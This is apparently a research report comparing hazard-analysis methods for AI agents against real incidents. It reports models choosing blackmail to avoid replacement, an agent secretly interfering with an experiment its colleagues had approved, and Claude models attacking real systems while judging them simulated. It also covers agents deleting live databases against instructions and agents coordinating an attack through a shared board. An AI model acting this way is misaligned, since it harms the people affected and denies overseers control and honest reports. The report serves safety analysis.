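In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments on 16 models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta. In the best-known experiment, a model with access to a fictional company's emails learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model could accept being replaced or try to blackmail the engineer. Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

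Anthropic deliberately left the models only a choice between failure and harm, and it acknowledged that real situations usually offer better options, so these rates don't show how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. But the experiments established that models from different developers would harm people to protect a goal or avoid replacement, which analysts could previously only list as a possibility.

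These results are now out of date, partly because Anthropic changed how it trains its models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the behaviour mainly to safety training that had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and hardly covered tool use. They first trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on thousands of examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This cut its average misbehaviour rate on three such tests only from 22% to 15%, while examples that included good ethical reasoning cut it to about 3%.

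But training on situations like those in the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Training on conversations in which the model advised people about ethical dilemmas did as well on the tests and better on a broader assessment. A company that reads "0% blackmail" in a model's documentation should therefore find out whether the developer trained the model on similar cases.

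Lynch and colleagues tested newer models in the summer of 2026. In one scenario, a research agent had objected to an experiment, and its human colleagues had decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs, though all of them sometimes interfered openly.

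An STPA table could contain the entry "the agent changes the experiment without permission", which would cover both changes the agent reports and changes it hides. The difference matters a lot in practice because the team can undo a change if the agent reports it.

Because there were only 20 runs, Gemini's true rate of hidden interference in this scenario could plausibly be between about 34% and 74%. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and had adjusted the scenario to some of the models, so they warn against ranking models by these results. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini's output included a remark that it might be in a test, so it could behave differently in real work.

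### Four incidents on real systems

Some of the most informative evidence came from tests that went wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident. In each case, the model was doing a security exercise that required it to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

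In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers later showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from the incident, one item at a time. The copies classified 79% of the items as coming from real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so about 1% of the time during the incident.

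Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic also found recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when doing so could cause harm. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most replays from that point.

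The researchers also measured how long a reminder keeps working. They replayed the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a message telling the model to deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the latest thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The scenarios Barrett and colleagues list don't include this effect, or a model that finds reasons to dismiss good evidence. Their diagram shows people as the controllers, so they consider people's mistaken beliefs about the AI. An analyst who drew the AI as a controller could have written "the agent misinterprets correct feedback", but couldn't have known that a reminder could lose so much of its effect within three turns.

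The assessment supports the argument that motive doesn't matter for identifying hazards. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. By September it considered the behaviour misaligned. Under both explanations, the hazard was that a model with instructions to attack could reach real systems. Anthropic believes that cutting off internet access, as intended, would have prevented all four incidents.

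The assessment also supports the objection about safeguards failing together. One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake, though other monitors would have caught it. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything or escape oversight, so the model's own judgement and a monitor can fail for the same reason even when the model isn't trying to defeat these safeguards.

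Anthropic says that its pre-release tests also didn't predict the incidents, because it had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The software running the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. The rates in real work are probably lower, but nobody knows by how much.

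Part of the likely cause was Anthropic's decision to release a version of Mythos 5 trained without tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made success impossible. Anthropic had also trained a version with these tasks, but chose the other partly because employees found it more usable. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. A company that buys a model could not find such a cause by analysing its own payment system.

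### Turning a hazard into a test

Analysis can identify where misaligned behaviour would do harm, and testing can show whether and how often it occurs. A tester who didn't know about the payment agent's approval limit might spend weeks trying to provoke blackmail instead of checking whether the agent splits invoices to stay under the limit. But an analyst who had never run the agent couldn't say how often it splits invoices, if ever.

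The company could combine the two by taking the unsafe command "the agent pays part of a large invoice without approval" and giving a test copy of the agent several hundred large invoices. It could make the clerk slow to test the outer misalignment scenario. To test the fading reminder, it could state the approval rule only once, at the beginning, and check whether the agent still follows it at the end of a long batch. If the agent splits invoices only late in the batch, repeating the rule before each payment might help, and the company could test that too.

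The agent might have behaved well only because it recognised the test, so the company should still have its payment software add up the payments for each order. That check takes little effort and works even if the estimate of the agent's behaviour is wrong.

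## Would any of the methods have foreseen the agent accidents of 2025 and 2026?

Accidents are a useful test of these methods because each one shows that at least one risk was real. After an agent deletes a company's database, we can ask whether an analysis done a month earlier would have listed that deletion and its cause.

Hindsight makes this question hard to answer. A vague entry such as "unclear accountability" looks like a prediction to someone who knows about the accident, though it would fit almost any other accident equally well. An analyst can also unintentionally word a function so that it covers the known failure. The accidents are also a skewed sample, because journalists write about lost databases and rarely about late payments to suppliers.

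A fair test therefore needs some rules:

1. Use only facts and documents that existed before the accident.
2. Ask each method's standard questions in their usual wording.
3. Record whether the answer names the cause or only the outcome.

The warning "the agent may delete important data" describes only an outcome. An engineer would know what to change if the warning gave the cause, such as "the agent's tests run on the live site's database".

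An experiment with agents suggests that this kind of detail matters. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline and ran current models on them. They also tested adding a warning after each result the agent got from its tools. When the warning named the specific hazard and its consequence, all five models did less harm, and one did harm in only 2% of runs. When the warning repeated a general rule, most of the harm remained. The experiment didn't test people, but people reading a risk list may well have the same trouble applying a general rule to a specific case.

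### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, tried out Replit's AI agent, which builds software from users' descriptions. Over nine days he had it build an app for a database of business contacts. Both the app and the database ran on Replit.

The agent had credentials for the live database, which was also used for development. The main safeguard was Lemkin's instructions. He had declared a code freeze and had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. SFist (2025) reports that it also had instructions to show him all proposed changes first. There had been warning signs. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin had already complained of unrequested changes, overwritten code and invented data.

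On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live database, with records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. He seems to have believed the agent's message that the deletion could not be undone. But Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes, as The Stack points out, and Replit recovered the data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in a statement quoted by Dhaka Stream that such a deletion "should never be possible".

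Wang, Alam and colleagues tested whether the shared database could explain the accident. In their version, the agent has to fix a bug during a code freeze, and the project's tests rebuild a table in the live database. An agent that runs the tests to check its work therefore wipes the records. Newer models did this in about half of the runs. In a matched version where the tests used a temporary database, the records survived all 15 runs. This is good evidence that a shared database is enough to cause such an accident, but the researchers didn't have Replit's logs, so the original agent may have deleted the data in another way.

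### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud company Railway.

The company's founder, Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it looked for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete data. The agent sent Railway a single command, which deleted the live database and the backups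 on the same volume within nine seconds.

After the deletion, the agent quoted one of its written rules, which prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The rule was about git, a tool for managing versions of code, so it didn't literally cover storage volumes. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That may be true, but a model's later explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted.

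The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway later recovered the missing data.

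Railway had a safeguard, but it didn't cover the route the agent took. Volumes that a person deleted through the dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while a command sent by a program deleted them at once. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account, which differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that every token had full powers, but Abdelwahab says Railway offered narrower ones and hadn't made the choice obvious. Crane also believed the recent backups were gone. According to Abdelwahab, Railway kept further copies elsewhere, and the deletion only made the backups look unavailable.

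Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to commands from programs, and it now delays deleting backups too. It also promised to make clearer what each token can do.

Much of this could have been discovered beforehand. On 13 April, a Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command and lost live data. When the customer asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour delay applied only to the dashboard, and quoted a warning in the company's documentation that the command was permanent. According to the documentation, wiping a volume also deletes its backups.

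### Applying the methods

The Replit and PocketOS accidents both happened during ordinary work, unlike Anthropic's incidents, which happened during security tests. Suppose that a Replit engineer did the analysis in June 2025, and that someone at PocketOS did it in mid-April 2026 and could read Railway's documentation.

**Principle checklist.** Human oversight was a standard principle by 2025, and an obvious question based on it is whether a person approves the agent's important actions. In both cases the analyst could have answered yes, because the agent had instructions to ask first. The analyst might still have listed unapproved deletion as a risk, but only as an outcome. A better question would be which actions the agent is *able* to take without approval, and an engineer at Replit who asked it could well have found the problem. But choosing that wording because of what happened would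 break the second rule. IMDA's advice on irreversible actions would also have helped, but the current version of its framework came out after both accidents.

In FMEA, the analyst lists the ways each function can fail and describes the effect of each failure. One function of Replit's agent was to change the database, and one way it could fail was by deleting a table. An engineer who knew that the live site used the same table would have written that the site would lose its data, and so would have identified the cause of the accident.

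At PocketOS, the agent's function was to fix problems in staging, and the obvious failures are that it doesn't fix them or that it breaks staging. Deleting volumes wasn't one of its functions, so that command would have had no row in the analyst's table. But "keep backups" is also a function, and the analyst would have asked how a backup could be missing when someone needs it. According to Railway's documentation, one way was that deleting a volume also deleted its backups. This failure explains why the accident looked so serious, but not how it began.

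**STPA** could have revealed two problems in the Replit accident. In its diagram, Lemkin gives commands to the agent, and the agent gives commands to the database. Deleting a table is unsafe when the live site depends on it. If the analyst asks how that command could go through during a freeze, the answer is that the freeze is only a message to the agent, and nothing between the agent and the database enforces it. The analyst also has to check what feedback the user gets, and Lemkin relied on the agent to tell him whether he could recover the data.

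For PocketOS, the analyst would probably draw an arrow from the agent to staging and none to the live data, since nobody intended the agent to have access to it. But the method also has the analyst check whether something could happen as if a controller had commanded it. That check might have led the analyst to find that Railway immediately carried out deletions requested by programs, but not necessarily to find the token. An analyst at Railway would have had an easier job, because two routes led to the same deletion and only one had a delay.

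**Threat model.** The access token at PocketOS was clearly worth protecting, so an analyst would have asked what a thief could do with it. The correct answer, that a thief could delete everything, leads to the cause of the accident even though no thief was involved. But Crane thought the token was for managing domains, so an analyst who only asked him would have written that a thief could redirect the company's website. The method would have found the cause only if someone had checked what the token could actually do.

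At Replit, the analyst might have imagined hostile text getting the agent to damage the live database. Separating the development database from the live one would have prevented both that attack and the accident. If the company had only filtered out hostile text, the accident would still have happened.

The table sets out the results. It is this report's own exercise, and nobody has repeated it.

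| Method | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Principle checklist | Outcome only | Outcome only |
| FMEA | Cause: the agent's changes reach the live site's data | Part of the cause: the backups disappear with the volume |
| STPA | Cause: nothing enforces the freeze | Part of the cause: a program can delete a volume at once |
| Threat model | Part of the cause: the agent can reach live data | Cause, if someone checks what the token can do |

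These results are weak evidence for ranking the methods. The analysis wasn't blind and covered only two accidents. Much of the difference between the columns is probably because the imagined engineer at Replit knew the whole system, while the one at PocketOS had to understand another company's product. The exercise also didn't count how many other entries each method would have produced. A company that found the shared database at number 140 on a list might still not have fixed it.

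A larger test would need several people to judge independently whether an entry names the cause. They might agree quite well after practice. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), two people practised on 100 reports of coding agents' failures and then classified 69 more. Their agreement with the lead researcher was 0.93 on one set and 1.00 on the other, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The clearest result is that the principle checklist scored low. It did so because in both accidents the company had a rule that matched the principle but had left the agent able to break it.

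### Real accidents and demonstrated attacks

The two accidents seem fairly typical of those that become public. Wang, Alam and colleagues collected 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and kept 199 that met their criteria. Of these, 72 were about incidents that had caused harm in real use, and another 89 were about attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products.

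| | Harm in real use | Demonstrated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 72 | 89 |
| With no attacker | 62 | 1 |
| Caused by prompt injection | 2 | 76 |

In real use, the most common causes were agents acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test one (23 incidents), and agents having authority that nobody had limited or checked (21). The most common harm was lost data.

A threat model built mainly from demonstrated attacks would therefore give a lot of attention to prompt injection and little to ordinary mistakes. As PocketOS shows, it could still reveal that an agent has too much authority, because a thief and a careless agent can misuse the same token. It would help less when an agent is allowed to use a command but runs it on the wrong target. FMEA and HAZOP cover that failure more directly.

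These figures may be unreliable. Language models assigned the causes, though another model that reclassified the 72 incidents agreed in 66 of them on whether there was an attacker. Companies may also stop many attacks or fail to notice them. News reports can be wrong too, and the researchers had to correct 76 of the 253 records. In one case, a headline said an agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster had investigated and blamed human error.

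Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *agent-risk*, had two language models independently check 23 taxonomies, surveys and governance frameworks, along with 30 incidents involving agents, for 20 characteristics that might affect risk. The aim was to choose six characteristics for further study, and the final six include long runs, incomplete logs and information that agents share. Comparing the documents with the incidents could in principle show what experts worry about too much or too little, but the final six don't show where the two disagree, because a characteristic could qualify by appearing often in either. Zhao and colleagues add that they also required their own framework to have something to contribute on each characteristic, which makes the choice partly circular.

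They did show why shared information matters. In one experiment, a second agent took over the files a first agent had been working on. Both agents broke the rules in 8.5% of runs, compared with the roughly 2% expected if their violations had been independent.

An incident from July 2026 might test whether a method can foresee failures between agents, which neither database accident does. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in security tests, in environments that should have been separate. Some agents had impossible tasks, and one of these opened a message board on a shared internal service to ask for help. About 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

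Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt the first step with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. When the settings listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted a request for it there. No agent posted when the settings listed a read-only service instead. In further runs with an explicit rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted.

An STPA diagram of the intended design would have no arrow between the agents. To find this failure, an analyst would have to list every service that two agents could both reach. Threat modellers routinely do this when they look for ways an attacker could get in, so they would have had a reasonable chance of noticing the shared service. Predicting that hundreds of agents would use it to organise an attack would have been much harder.

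### A hundred earlier AI incidents

Safety engineers can investigate accidents with CAST (causal analysis based on system theory), the counterpart of STPA. The investigator draws the control structure as it was, then asks what each person or machine did that contributed to the loss and why it seemed reasonable at the time. The second question helps guard against hindsight.

In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, a study for Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, Walsh and Schulker (2025) examined 100 incidents from a public database. They found seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards that recurred. The most common losses were injury or death and damage to property, often because a vehicle or other moving machine got too close to something. Others included lost freedom and lost income, mainly from systems that help make decisions in courts,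 workplaces and social services. Few of the systems in these incidents were agents.

Walsh and Schulker concluded that the losses and hazards weren't specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions and the ways they come about might be. The Railway customer's mistake in April 2026 fits this well. By their own account, the customer deleted the wrong volume themselves, and lost live data through the same command as PocketOS. Cursor, however, searched an unrelated file for a token and used it without asking, which seems more particular to agents. If this pattern holds, a company can reuse the losses and hazards identified for older systems and spend its time on how an agent might cause them.

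The one incident worked through in full involved a health system that used a model to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The Black patients it enrolled were much sicker than the white patients. The developers had trained the model to predict insurance costs as a stand-in for medical need, but some groups use fewer services than they need. CAST also revealed causes outside the model. The administrators who approved it didn't know how it calculated the scores, and nobody got feedback on how well it worked in use. Making doctors responsible for the final choice would help only if they didn't share the model's bias.

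A principle checklist might have worked well here. A question about fairness leads naturally to comparing Black and white patients, and such a comparison revealed the problem. Using the checklist would have revealed the outcome, but someone would still have had to trace it to the use of insurance costs.

### What an incident record needs

Public accounts of accidents often lack the information needed to check whether a method would have foreseen them. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, had a flaw that allowed a malicious email to extract private data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the public advisories don't explain why the assistant followed the email's hidden instructions. It may have mistaken them for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

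Ezell and colleagues divide causes into three groups: the system's design, the circumstances in which it was working, and the agent's errors in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. Investigators need three kinds of information to tell these causes apart. The last column shows how each kind applies to PocketOS.

| Information | Examples | A question about PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, text the agent read, its reasoning, and each action with its time | Had the agent seen anything showing that the volume held live data? |
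| System records | The model's version, its settings and recent changes | Had an update changed how the agent treated its rules? |
| Tool records | What each tool can do, and how the agent got access | Did anything show the agent what the token was for? |

They recommend putting the less sensitive details in the incident report and keeping the rest for investigators who ask. This has to happen quickly because, when they wrote, Anthropic normally stored conversations for 30 days, and some business customers had agreements that it would store nothing.

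It also matters whether the log records when harm occurred. Zhao and colleagues tested how well they could use old logs to predict the effect of a safeguard that stops an agent partway through a task. When the logs recorded harm at each step, they could show that harm would occur in at most 6.4% of runs. When the logs recorded only whether harm had occurred at some point, the lowest limit they could show was 15.9%, because they couldn't tell whether the safeguard would have stopped the agent in time.

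Public databases are starting to require more detail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) requires an entry on how the agent's actions led to the harm, and marks details as missing if the sources don't support them. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting reports isn't enough to learn from incidents, and that causal analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage.

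To test foresight, investigators also need to know what people could have known beforehand. Ezell and colleagues suggest linking to archived copies of a tool's public documentation from the time of the incident. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about what Railway told its customers about tokens in April 2026, and an archived copy would have settled this. A dated copy of the company's own risk analysis would be even better, because nobody would have to imagine what an analyst might have written.

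## How much does the answer depend on who does the analysis and how long they take?

The results for Replit and PocketOS depended heavily on how well the imagined analyst knew the system. Real analysts also differ in how well they know the system and the method, and in how much time they have.

### Why two teams using one method produce different lists

Suppose two teams apply STPA to the payment agent, and neither makes a mistake. The first includes the suppliers' billing software in its diagram and counts only lost money as a loss. It finds that a reminder with a new invoice number can lead to a double payment, but it has no reason to look for late payments. The second team includes only the company's own systems and counts late payment as a loss. It finds that Polish suppliers wait longer to be paid, and may well miss the double payment. If the first team also writes a separate entry for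 each cause, its list will be longer too.

Teams can also disagree about severity for good reasons. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) gives the example of a robot arm moving unexpectedly, which is of low severity in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic and critical in the home of someone with dementia. Siddique also says that five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees of the same system. This is plausible, but the paper gives no data for it. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) is favourable to STPA but concludes that its completeness, like that of other methods, depends on the participants' expertise and imagination.

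Few studies have directly measured how closely two human teams agree when they use the same method. The two lists from the London blood-thinner clinic differed a lot, but the groups had different members as well as different methods. Without a second FMEA group, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the method.

### How much training matters

People can use STPA's vocabulary without doing most of STPA. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, describe auditing a government project that had spent years applying the method to an important information system, with disappointing results. The engineers were talented but had no formal training in STPA and no experienced facilitator. The auditors scored the work on 70 items based on the industry standard. The team had fully addressed none of them and hadn't addressed 57 at all. The standard came out only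 in March 2025, which partly excuses the team.

Thomas helped develop STPA, and Young created a version of it for security. Their explanation is believable, but if a poor result always means that someone did STPA badly, no result can count against STPA. The audit also scored the team's procedure and didn't measure which hazards the team had missed.

Other evidence on training is mixed. In a 2021 project that MIT summarises, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission attended seminars and workshops on STPA, then used it to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Thomas also co-wrote that report. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that people there found it hard to learn how much detail to put in a control structure. Most people who attended a three-day workshop enjoyed it but didn't go on to try STPA on their own systems.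 A company that plans to have each team analyse its own agent should probably expect the same problems.

### A fertiliser plant and an aircraft factory

Leveson considers a study of a fertiliser plant the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team analysed the system that removes carbon dioxide and produced 436 recommended actions. None of them called for shutting off a supply of seal gas when another unit tripped, and this gap later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Jamal, Arif and colleagues (2022) then had a qualified STPA team analyse the same system. The team knew nothing about the fire and could use only information from before the plant opened, but it identified the cause. It had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time, which is less than a quarter of the person-hours if everyone worked throughout.

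This is good evidence that STPA can find a real cause that a long and careful HAZOP missed, but much weaker evidence that STPA usually finds more. The STPA analysis came after the fire, on a system where HAZOP had already missed the cause, so on that point STPA could only match HAZOP or beat it. A fair count would also include plants where HAZOP had found the cause of a later accident, or had prevented one. Thomas co-wrote the study. Leveson's account doesn't include the length of the STPA list or how many of the 436 actions were missing from that list.

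*Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety* (Peper, 2017) compared STPA with a standard risk assessment at an aerospace factory that was introducing automated equipment. The two teams had similar skills and few members in common. A company expert led the standard assessment, while a newly trained employee led the STPA. This should have favoured the standard method, but Peper still concluded that STPA was better suited to the factory.

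But the criteria gave STPA an advantage. Several were about whether a method covers flaws in software requirements, the role of management, and the reasons behind people's mistakes. Leveson, who supervised the thesis, helped design STPA to cover these things, so it could score well without finding more hazards. The STPA team also worked second, so it could benefit from anything people had learned from the first assessment.

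### Risks found per hour

By a rough calculation, the SWIFT group in the clinic study listed 6.1 risks per person-hour and the FMEA group 2.4. SWIFT was about two and a half times as efficient by this measure, but the SWIFT group's list had no full match for any of the hazards that the FMEA group rated highest.

In Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment, students took about as long with FMEA as with fault tree analysis, and the researchers described both as apparently more efficient than STPA.

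Published timings for principle checklists are hard to find, so here is an invented example. Someone answers 20 questions about the payment agent in two hours and lists ten risks, or five an hour. An STPA takes 40 hours and lists 30 risks, including eight of those ten. That is 0.75 an hour, or 0.55 counting only the 22 new ones. The checklist finds risks much faster at first, but the company couldn't find 200 by spending 40 hours on it, because answering the same 20 questions again would reveal very little.

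The extra 40 hours are better judged by the losses they prevent. At €80 an hour, they cost €3,200. In the FMEA example, forged emails cost the company €8,000 a year on average, so an analysis that prevented them would pay for itself in under five months. However, the company had already learned from the checklist's accountability question that the agent can change bank details without approval. The benefit of STPA is therefore limited to what the company would otherwise have missed, such as an approval that stays valid after the account number changes. If that flaw causes a tenth of the loss, the analysis takes four years to pay for itself.

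*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas of Google's first trial of STPA, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and finding these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If "part-time" means half their hours, the analysis took about 800 hours, or 200 per incident. If it means one day a week, it took about 320 hours, or 80 per incident. Either is a small amount of work for a company of Google's size. But the incidents had apparently already happened, so hindsight may have helped the engineers find the defects.

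Later analyses were faster. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) puts the effort at "engineer-weeks" per analysis and reports finding hundreds of scenarios across several systems. It illustrates the kind of problem with a 2021 outage, in which a program that trims unused computing quotas received a wrong usage figure and scheduled a cut that would leave an important service short. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a warning, and the cut went ahead. The payment agent has the same weakness if nobody reads the nightly reviewer's flags.

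Thomas and Young say that the US Air Force took one to two weeks to apply STPA before test flights of an aircraft flown by AI. Rismani and colleagues needed 10 to 12 hours for each part of their three AI systems, with one person leading the work. So an STPA can take from a couple of days to several months, and a company can't compare that with the time a checklist takes until it has decided how much of the system to cover.

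### When a language model does the analysis

Early tests of language models on hazard analysis had modest results. In 2023, Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's answers about hazards. In 2024, Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas found that about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA needed correction by an expert. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2025) tested four leading models, and only 19% to 37% of their scenarios made sense. Siddique, who summarises all three studies, describes the technology as useful but inconsistent. Models have improved greatly since then. The percentages also measure how many entries were good, and a list of only good entries can still miss the worst hazard.

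The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* makes a model work more systematically. The model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. Ordinary software then creates a blank entry for each of the four ways each command could be unsafe, and the model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. This would prevent gaps like the one in the coding agent study, where a whole column of the table was left blank and a model had also helped with the analysis.

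The researchers ran the tool with five models from different companies on a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The models' averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. Each command can have at most four unsafe control actions, so the model with the highest average must have listed at least 46 commands per system on average, while the one with the lowest may have listed as few as 12. Much of the difference probably arose when the models drew the control structure, before they considered what could be unsafe. Human teams also differ at that stage.

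When the researchers repeated the analyses with four of the models, the totals were mostly similar, but analyses with similar totals can still differ in content. In another test, a pair of models analysed the tool itself three times under each of five sets of instructions, one of them empty. With the fullest instructions, the number of entries varied by only 2.4%, but the runs agreed least about which of the tool's 29 safety principles appeared in the analysis. They scored 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. Runs with a different set of instructions scored 0.82, though their totals varied by 14.6%.

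Agreement also depends on how researchers match the entries, and the same two lists could appear to mostly agree or mostly disagree under different methods. An early version of the tool compared labels, so it showed total disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names. The current version compares words. When the researchers compared meanings, the match rates for most kinds of entry rose by 43 to 61 percentage points. They treat the higher figures as an upper limit, since two entries can have similar meanings and still describe different hazards.

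The hazards behind the 29 principles include an unlogged model call and a false system description that steers the analysis. The researchers gave the tool a description of itself and used a keyword search to count how many of the principles appeared in its analysis. Two strong models together found 26, and two weaker ones found 15. So the choice of analyst matters for AI too, even with the same method and description. The test can't reveal hazards the researchers missed, because it checked the analysis only against their own list.

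### How AI suggestions can narrow a search

Starting from an AI's draft may make an analyst less likely to notice what is missing. Siddique describes four ways this could happen. The analyst might think in the draft's categories, spend most of the time checking its entries, doubt any hazard the AI didn't list, or be given less time because managers saw how quickly the AI produced the draft.

He models each effect as the fraction of the analyst's ability that remains: 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6. Multiplied together, they leave about 10%. Suppose the AI finds a share *a* of all hazards, an unaided analyst finds a share *h*, and *s* is the fraction of ability that remains. Together they find:

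Q = a + (1 − a) × s × h

With a = 0.65 and h = 0.85, Q is 68%, less than the 85% the analyst would have found alone. If the analyst instead writes a list first and then asks the AI for additions, Siddique's model gives 90%.

Siddique chose these numbers as illustrations, and nobody has measured them in safety work. The comparison is also uneven, because he assumes that managers cut the analyst's time by 40% in the 68% case but not in the 90% case. With the same cut in both cases, the analyst who writes a list first also ends up at about 67%, so the order of work helps only if the analyst keeps enough time. Siddique also says that starting from a draft does no harm once the AI finds 74% of hazards by itself, but his formula gives a threshold of about 84%. A strong current model might pass either threshold on some systems.

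The general idea has some support from a field experiment in consulting. Siddique cites the 2023 study, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI assistance lowered the performance of 758 consultants by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. For the payment agent, the clerk and an engineer could take the simple precaution of spending an hour on their own list before they open the AI's. The clerk may know things that no document mentions, such as that they sometimes skip the phone call at the end of the month.

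### Is the checklist still cheaper?

A language model can answer a checklist or draft an STPA, so AI reduces the time both take. It probably saves more time on STPA, where much of the work is repetitive. A model can also read a lot of documentation quickly, which at PocketOS could have turned up Railway's warning that the deletion command was permanent.

Someone still has to review the results, and at five minutes each, 183 unsafe control actions take about 15 hours. That is longer than Rismani and colleagues spent analyzing one whole part of a system by hand. If only 19% to 37% of the entries make sense, as in the 2025 HAZOP study, reviewers spend 14 to 26 minutes for each sensible one they find. Better models will raise that share, but they may also produce longer lists. A company with hundreds of low-risk agents therefore still has a good reason to use a short checklist, whose answers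 people have time to read.

Long lists also make it harder to see what matters. In a pilot for *Combining STPA and BDD for Safety Analysis and Verification in Agile Development* (2018), six students found the full STPA report too complicated, so the researchers cut it down to the parts the students needed. Thomas and Young warn that long spreadsheets aren't enough, and advise analysts to show each group in the organisation the findings most relevant to it.

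The company can shorten the reading by grouping entries by remedy. If the clerk has to phone the supplier before any change of bank details takes effect, that rule deals with the misread digit, the forged email, the old email that the agent processes again, and the account that changes after approval. An AI might turn these into 40 entries, but the company could check them together and spend its time on entries the rule doesn't cover, such as the split invoice.
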